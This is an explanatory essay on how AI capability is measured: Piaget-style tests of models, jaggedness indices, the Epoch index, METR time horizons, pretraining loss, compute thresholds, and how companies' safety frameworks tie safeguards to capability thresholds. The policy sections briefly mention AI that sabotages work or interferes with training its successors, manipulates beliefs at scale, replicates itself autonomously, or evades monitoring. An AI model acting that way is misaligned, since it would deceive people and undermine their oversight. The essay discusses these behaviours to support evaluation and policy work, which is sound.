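If AI developed as Piaget thought children do, models would master early abilities before late ones. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models that can process images on 1,503 questions about twelve abilities, which they assigned to Piaget's stages. On average the models did better on the late abilities than on the early ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people, OpenAI's GPT-4o and QVQ-72B, an openly available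 model:

| Ability | Assigned stage | People | GPT-4o | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Sensorimotor | 88.1 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Seeing from another person's position | Concrete operational | 92.0 | 43.1 | 83.3 |
| Conservation | Concrete operational | 88.9 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82.0 | 85.2 | 30.7 |
| Mechanical reasoning | Formal operational | 87.7 | 77.5 | 49.6 |
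| Using tools | Formal operational | 91.9 | 96.9 | 94.8 |

GPT-4o beat people at understanding intentions but did far worse than them at judging how things look from another position. QVQ-72B had the opposite pattern, and several other openly available models resembled it. So the reverse of Piaget's order doesn't fit AI models either.

Larger models did better overall, but their gains were smaller on seven of the nine early abilities than on the late ones, and they were worse than smaller models at taking another person's viewpoint. Scores on three of the earliest abilities correlated only weakly with scores on most of the later ones. In children we might expect early abilities to support later ones, but these models seem to have acquired many of the later ones differently.

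Li and colleagues tested finished models, so they couldn't observe the order in which any single model learned its abilities. Their assignment of abilities to stages is also open to question. They placed tool use in Piaget's formal stage, but toddlers use spoons long before then. To test whether models know that hidden objects still exist, they used videos of a ball under one of several shuffled cups. This also requires tracking the right cup, which makes it much harder than a baby's task of looking for a toy under a cloth.

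A model can also answer correctly without having the ability being tested. The researchers altered 45 of the questions so that the right answer became the wrong one. Some models that did well on the originals, including GPT-4o, scored below chance on the altered versions, which suggests that they had relied on familiar patterns. Piaget's critics had found that a small change in procedure could change the stage a child appeared to be in, and AI test results call for the same caution.

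A newer study, *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), compared models including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on the same tasks. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every math question correctly in one of the comparisons. But every model was close to chance on mental rotation, which involves deciding which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is a mirror image.

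These results partly support the coherence claim. Larger models tended to do poorly on the same tasks as the children, and on math, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made errors like those of less able children. But within a task, the agreement was modest. Children did relatively better at addition and models at fractions. Models also did better at rotating solid shapes than flat ones, the reverse of the pattern in children. The images were shrunk to 512 by 512 pixels and the length of answers was limited, so models might do better with sharper images or more room to reason.

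*CogToM* (2026) tested reasoning about other people's thoughts and feelings and found what it calls a "developmental inversion" in many models, with accuracy rising from the tasks that children master early to those they master late. This is a different problem for a stage model from horizontal décalage, where we know which task comes first and have to wait for the other. When the order is inverted, passing the harder task is no reason to expect success on the easier one.

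### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on this unevenness. Morris also led the earlier Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI. For each task, the researchers subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

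They then clip the result, for example by counting anything above 3 as 3 and anything below −3 as −3, so that one very large strength can't dominate. The *jaggedness index* J is the standard deviation of the clipped values across tasks. A model with the same lead over people on every task, or the same deficit on every task, has a J of 0.

The example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The average competitor got 6.24 of the 15 AIME problems right, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. It scored 41 percent on the puzzles, where humans averaged 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8, so its z there is −1.02. The two z values average 0.49, and each lies about 1.50 from that mean, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has z values of 2.29 and 0.47, which give a mean of 1.38 and a J of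 0.91.

With two tasks, J is half the gap between them. The gap narrowed because Gemini improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics, but other tasks could easily have produced a different trend. If we add a third task on which both models stay two standard deviations below people, J rises slightly, from 1.70 for the older model to 1.76 for the newer one, so the newer model is more jagged. A perfect score of 15 in the competition also gives a z of only 2.50, so Gemini had little room to pull further ahead there. Morris and colleagues call their two-task comparison a simplified scenario and present it only to illustrate the method.

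The comparison groups also differ. People who take AIME are strong mathematics students, while the puzzle scores come from a broader group. If both models were compared with ordinary adults, they would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise J to about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Individual people are uneven too, so their J values would also be a useful comparison. If two tests correlate at 0.5 among people and the scores follow a normal curve, about 7 percent of people would have a J above 0.91, and fewer than 1 in 300 would have one above 1.50. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro's profile on these two tasks would be unusual for a person, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be very rare.

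Because z-scores are clipped at 3, a model that just reaches 3 in mathematics counts the same as one that is far better than any mathematician. If a system passed this limit on every task, its J would be 0, however much its abilities differed. J can therefore fall as a system's weak abilities approach human level, even while its strong ones move further beyond anyone's.

### What an average hides

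Suppose one system scores 60 on each of five abilities, and another scores 100, 100, 90, 10 and 0. Both average 60, but the first system's *floor*, its lowest score, is 60, while the second's is 0. The second system also has three *spikes*, abilities on which it scores far above its floor. It would be the better choice for a job that needs only those three abilities, but useless for one that needs all five.

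The same problem affects the best-known attempt to give AI systems a single score for general intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each one up to 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
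|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score more than doubled, but the lowest score stayed at 0 because neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can be misleading, because a system could score 90 percent and still lack this ability. They recommend reporting the score for each ability.

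Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions," in which developers use a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a model that can't remember last week's work can reread the whole project each time, if it can take in enough text at once. They consider this expensive and unlikely to work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Whether such a workaround should count depends on why the model is being assessed. A researcher studying how the model learns should probably ignore it, but a company that wants a program written only needs it to work.

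Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general system's strengths shouldn't cancel out its failures. He replaces the ordinary average of the scores s₁ to sₙ with a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Fourati's final score is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5 from 58 to 24 percent. (He used a total for GPT-5 one point higher than the one in the table.)

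The direction of this correction makes sense, but its size depends heavily on how the formula treats a zero. A single zero would make the result 0 for every p of 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full ability. If he used one hundredth, which is still a negligible ability, GPT-5 would score about 36 percent. He also considers an imaginary successor that differs from GPT-5 only in memory storage, which rises from 0 to 30 percent. Its ordinary average would be 61 percent, only 3 points above GPT-5's, but its score by his formula would be about 55 percent, compared with GPT-5's 24. So the formula's score depends mostly on whether any ability is at zero.

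Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24 percent by noting that it is closer than the ordinary average, 58 percent, to the 10 to 18 percent that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles. A match with one difficult test isn't strong evidence, since an easier test would have matched the ordinary average better. No single formula can be right for every use, because tasks differ in how far one ability can make up for another.

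### Predicting success from what a task demands

ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels) rates tasks on 18 dimensions, such as attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Researchers run a model on many rated tasks to work out its ability profile, then compare the profile with a new task's ratings to predict whether the model will succeed.

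The ratings start at 0 and normally go up to 5, and a model's ability on a dimension is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 in mathematics and 2 in spatial reasoning. It will probably solve an algebra problem that demands level 3 in mathematics, but fail a box-folding question that demands level 3 in both. You couldn't predict this difference from the model's average ability of 3.

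The profiles also help explain why researchers have long disagreed about whether AI can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that some reasoning tests require only basic problem-solving, while others demand advanced logic and specialist knowledge. Researchers who reached opposite conclusions had often used tests of different difficulty. The study also found that many benchmarks test abilities they were not meant to measure, which is another reason not to infer an ability from a benchmark's name.

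An early version of the work, released in 2025, covered 15 models and about 16,000 questions. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reported that it predicted success or failure correctly about 88 percent of the time for GPT-4o and a large version of Meta's Llama. As with Guttman's scales, we can't judge this figure without knowing how often simple guessing would have been right.

An AI model rates the demands by following written instructions, so a flaw in the instructions can affect every prediction. The 18 dimensions may also leave out something that matters, such as whether a model stays on track during a job that lasts days. Researchers can only build a profile for a model they have already tested, so ADeLe can't predict which abilities the next model will gain. It can still help a company predict how an existing model will handle a new task, without assuming that abilities arrive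 together.

### Whether the gaps will close

Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but they consider that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it is bad at. Individual gaps can close quickly. On the ten-ability scale, GPT-4 scored zero for both vision and hearing, while GPT-5 scored 4 points for vision and 6 for hearing. Gemini went from 41 to 75 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in one generation, moving from below the human average to above it.

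Krakauer argues that AI is becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the largest component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among those from the next six months, and 64 percent among later ones. He links the decline to models that reason at length before answering, which are especially good at hard mathematics. But the last group contains only four models, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Top models also scored close to the maximum on some of these tests, so small differences between them may mean little. Zhu's much larger set of newer models still has a strong general factor.

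How developers train their models is probably a better guide. If the abilities are largely separate, as in Epoch AI's contingent world, developers can keep raising all of them but have to pay for each improvement. They will close the gaps that customers notice and leave others open. They can also train models most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which may be why AI proved famous theorems before it became dependable at office work. New gaps would then keep appearing as old ones closed, even while the models' weakest abilities improved.

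We could test this by choosing unusual tasks now, keeping them secret, and giving them to each new generation of models. Scores on these tasks should rise along with other scores in the deep world and lag behind them in the contingent world. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Tests that the best models fail also attract attention, and once developers work on them, a rising score no longer shows that abilities improve together on their own.

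## Single-number scales of AI capability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number can rank them fairly reliably. People who plot such a number against time to measure how fast AI is improving, or to predict when it will reach some later level, also need the common-quantity claim, which is that the number tracks one underlying thing in steps of a known size. Researchers have tried an index built from many benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the model's skill at predicting text. Some scaling laws use the amount of training computation.

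### Joining benchmarks together

Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new benchmarks are too hard for old models, so few tests can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI's solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which links benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out, this makes it possible to place a model that has taken only some of the tests. The equation is

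score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best fit all of them.

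With α = 1, a model that scores 88 percent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) = 0.88. A model that scores 27 percent is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) = 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart.

That 3 depends on the logistic curve as well as on the scores. Other S-shaped curves convert the same scores into different distances:

| Assumed curve | Distance from 27% to 88% | Distance from 88% to 98% |
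|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Normal | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Cauchy | 3.4 | 13.4 |

The units differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. On the logistic curve, the first gain is about one and a half times the second. On the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100 percent much more slowly, the second gain is almost four times the first. The models rank in the same order on all three curves.

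Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so charts of the two look much the same. He worries more about the benchmarks. People write new ones to tell the latest models apart, and if these separate models more sharply than the old ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. The α in the equation is meant to correct for this, but it works only if every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. Epoch AI also has only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

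The zero and the unit are arbitrary too. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later, on a new scale, at 150. So nobody can use the index to say that one model is twice as capable as another.

A single score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies between fields or whether it can do an employee's work, which may be what a buyer most wants to know. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) describes a gap that has lasted through most generations of Claude, although the shortfall in math may be narrowing. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

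### Time horizons

METR uses a unit that is easier to picture, the *50 percent time horizon*. It is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure after timing people with relevant expertise. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

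A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

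METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the equation:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. This is nearly Epoch AI's equation, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 82 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of 12-hour tasks and 30 percent of 48-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only about 1.2 hours.

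### Running out of long tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated.

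Claude Opus 4.6 had just reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Understanding AI gives as 5 to 66 hours. It had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit, and small choices in the analysis changed the estimate a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and the fitted curve had to slope gently to account for them. Removing those failures let the curve drop more steeply and cross 50 percent success at a shorter task length.

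When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

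Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but METR often has to estimate how long those tasks would take a person. By its own analysis, 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 40 hours could take only 10.

### Straight on one chart, exponential on another

Plotted against time, the Epoch index rises in a nearly straight line, while METR's horizon curves upward increasingly steeply. Lewis argues that the two charts show nearly the same picture on different axes, and that AI capability has "no good y-axis." On METR's tasks, the horizon roughly doubles with every additional 6 percentage points in the share of tasks passed. A model that passes 30 more tasks in every hundred therefore has a horizon about 32 times as long, so the same improvement can look steady or explosive depending on which number we plot.

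If we treat hours as amounts of capability, we get odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, less than three months later, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5, so one update would count as a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 between a one-second task and Opus 4.5's horizon.

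Lewis thinks the logarithmic version fits our ordinary idea of ability better, because the time people need grows exponentially as problems get harder for them. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks from METR's code, but few people would call them ten times as capable. Even so, the steps on a logarithmic scale may not be equal. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that the difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

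The choice of scale also affects when progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90 percent acceleration in the index in April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizons that October. Epoch AI considers the two consistent, and both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. Lewis suspects that the tests may have produced the apparent acceleration. Both measures combine short or simple tests with later ones that require many steps. If a task has ten steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 95 percent raises the success rate on the whole task from 35 to 60 percent. Models could have improved steadily and still appeared to accelerate once the longer tasks began to count. He doesn't claim to have proved this, which would be hard because reasoning models and multi-step benchmarks arrived at about the same time.

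### How well the extrapolations have done

A scale can be useful for forecasting without measuring capability. Lewis accepts that football statisticians can predict who will win without defining what makes a player good. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." If the purpose is forecasting, we can check the forecasts and ignore whether the scale's steps are equal.

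The scenario *AI 2027* came with a curve on which the time horizon grew faster and faster. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, whose 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. A reader replied that the curve put this figure at 4 hours by the end of the year. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of about one hour. Another reader noted that the scenario predicted a top score of 85 percent on a coding benchmark by the end of August 2025, but the actual top score that month was about 75 percent.

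A forecaster who simply continued the old trend would have made the opposite mistake. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts growth in the 50 percent horizon at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. METR gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025. At the old rate, the best model in February 2026 should have had a horizon of just under 4 hours, but METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was 12. The newer rate gives about 10.5 hours, which is much closer, but it comes from a fit to most of the same period. (METR also changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.)

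The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and feedback, took up a sizable share of computing spending. METR's November update still found exponential progress on some abilities, but the prediction has another year to come true, so it's too early to call it wrong.

Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal benchmarks, has had a similar test. The company fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its leading models, ending with Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Two models then came out within days of each other in April 2026. Opus 4.7 scored 1 point above the line, and the more capable Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend.

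All of these forecasters correctly expected improvement, as anyone watching the field would have. On METR's scale, both the accelerating curve and the old trend were off by a factor of three or four on the size of the improvement within a year.

### OpenAI's case for pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a scale based on *pretraining loss*, which doesn't require tasks or exam questions. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model does this on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next piece a probability of about 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

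In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from this one process, and that developers' other methods mainly harness it. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by loss and agree on safety standards that set limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

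overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists his main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (OpenAI didn't name that model, as a chart in Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, makes clear.) Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

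This turns loss into a capability ladder, with particular abilities expected at particular values. OpenAI published the match between 0.76 and new mathematics after the mathematics had appeared, so it isn't a successful prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a real forecast, but people can't score it until they agree on what counts as transformative.

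Dates are no easier to predict on this scale than on the others. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, the drop from about 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years, but it took less than one. A further drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

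Some of the acceleration may not be real. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the graph's shape could be an artifact of the measurement. One possible cause is that recent models have trained on more code than earlier ones.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw serious problems with using loss as a limit.

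One is that loss doesn't register what models gain from reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article, lists OpenAI models with their loss and their scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
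| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. That is more than a year's progress at the rate Anthropic found for its own models, 13.6 points a year. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

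GPT-4.5 is the hardest case for the claim that the scales measure a common quantity. It beats o3 on loss but scores 12 points lower on the index, so the two scales can't both measure overall capability. Pachocki could answer that loss measures the base model and the index measures what developers have made of it. That distinction is reasonable, but a safety limit has to cover the finished model too. His proposal allows for this by including other measurements, but he doesn't specify how much weight they would carry.

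Developers can also change the loss without changing what a model can do, for example by formatting the test differently. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could have any level of capability. Even honest loss figures from two companies aren't comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code; only the slopes of their curves can be compared. A shared limit of 0.70 would therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic unless they measured loss on the same text and kept that text out of their training data.

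Kaplan also objects that if companies couldn't lower the loss any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He would prefer to track several things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much models improve when loss stays the same. He predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, dating from January 2025 to July 2026, using each model's loss and release date. Together, loss and release date accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of their progress would have happened without any improvement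 in loss.

If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so that models gain about 14 points over two years instead of 27. Ivanov thinks this might still be worthwhile. His findings also weaken the worry about code, since he got similar results using loss on code, web pages and other text.

He is much less sure that the figure applies to a world with a cap. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would spend more on everything else, so progress at a fixed loss might be faster than it was among his 19 models. The "half the speed" figure also depends on a point on the Epoch index representing the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes.

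### Limits on computing power

Legislators had already chosen a simpler number, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, applies to models above 10²⁶. Like the watts on the Kardashev scale, computation has a true zero and equal steps, so 10²⁶ operations are ten times as many as 10²⁵. A developer can also estimate the total before training begins, but nobody can know the loss until training is under way or the index score until the model has been tested.

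But computation is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more from it. If they needed half as much each year for the same result, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵ in a little over three years, putting an equally capable model below California's threshold. This is why a METR employee, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, considered loss a much better basis for limits than computation. More efficient pretraining lowers a model's loss even when the computing budget stays the same.

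One advantage of computation over loss is that it can include later training. California's total explicitly counts reinforcement learning, so a company that shifted its effort there would still move toward the threshold. The EU also leaves room for judgment, since the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. Neither law's total includes the computation a model uses to answer questions after training, so a company can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer without getting closer to either threshold.

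## What happened to safety commitments tied to capability thresholds

Regulators can use training computation to decide which models to examine, but it doesn't show what those models can do. AI companies base their own safety policies on abilities instead. In a *frontier safety framework*, a company describes a dangerous ability, called a *capability threshold*, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times, usually giving its reasons, which makes it the best-documented attempt to tie safety decisions to a capability ladder.

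### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic (2026) calls these promises *if-then commitments*. Each needs a described ability, a test for it, a required safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree is one example of such training. To test for this ability, the company can ask the model biology questions or support a trial in which people attempt laboratory work with the model's help. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run it.

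The consequence of crossing a capability threshold was clearest in earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 version, the company could release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one but the required safeguards were already in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to find adequate temporary protections or withdraw the model.

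Like a gate based on technology readiness levels, an if-then commitment relies on the consequence claim. The company assumes that the capability named in the commitment makes serious harm more likely and that the promised safeguard makes it less likely. But an AI developer may gain by rating its model too low, whereas a weapons contractor may gain by rating its technology too high.

### Thresholds at three companies

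OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares OpenAI's version of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 with Anthropic's of July 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon; at a separate threshold, replaces the rare experts needed for new kinds | "High" if it helps novices make known biological or chemical threats; "Critical" if it helps experts create new ones | Helps people with limited resources cause mass harm |
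| AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | "High" if it is like giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant; "Critical" if it delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time | Substantially speeds up AI progress; at a separate threshold, automates any of the company's AI research teams |
| What the company must do | Carry out its own plan for that threshold; stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry | Add safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Review a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before release |
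| If competitors do less | Doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone | May relax its requirements, but must say so publicly | Warns that one company's security is worth much less if others don't match it |

All three companies set separate thresholds for each danger, much as Piaget's successors gave children a level for each subject, but they don't agree on which dangers to include. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic has none. Google DeepMind also has one for AI that manipulates people's beliefs on a large scale. Anthropic has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, for instance by interfering with the training of successor systems.

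OpenAI has also simplified its levels. Its first version, from December 2023, graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. The 2025 version keeps only high and critical, the two grades that require the company to act.

### Levels for models, then levels for safeguards

Anthropic began with a more conventional ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act on their own. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined, but promised to write the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

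Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally described both a model and its protections. A model got the same ASL-3 label whether it reached that level through its knowledge of biology or its ability to act autonomously. This was a form of the coherence claim, because the label was most useful if the two abilities arrived together and called for similar protections. In October 2024 Anthropic began using ASLs only for sets of safeguards, with separate capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needed. This let the company match protections to specific dangers.

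The same revision demoted autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and obtain resources without human help. Under the 2023 policy, this ability would have triggered ASL-3. From October 2024 it was only a checkpoint, at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original trigger so that some threshold would be in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication at the level it had first considered didn't require ASL-3 protections.

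Anthropic had dropped one of its consequence claims, and it may have been right to. Doctors redraw cancer stages using patient outcomes, but Anthropic had no outcomes to consult, because no model had escaped and spread on its own. Its experts had changed their judgment between 2023 and 2024 without such evidence.

Anthropic also changed how it scheduled its tests. The original policy tracked *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer to warn the company well before a model reached the threshold. The buffer works only if people know roughly how much ability a sixfold increase brings, which is a version of the common-quantity claim. Anthropic concluded that the science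 of testing wasn't mature enough for it to determine how large a buffer it needed, and removed the figure. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the maximum interval from three months to six.

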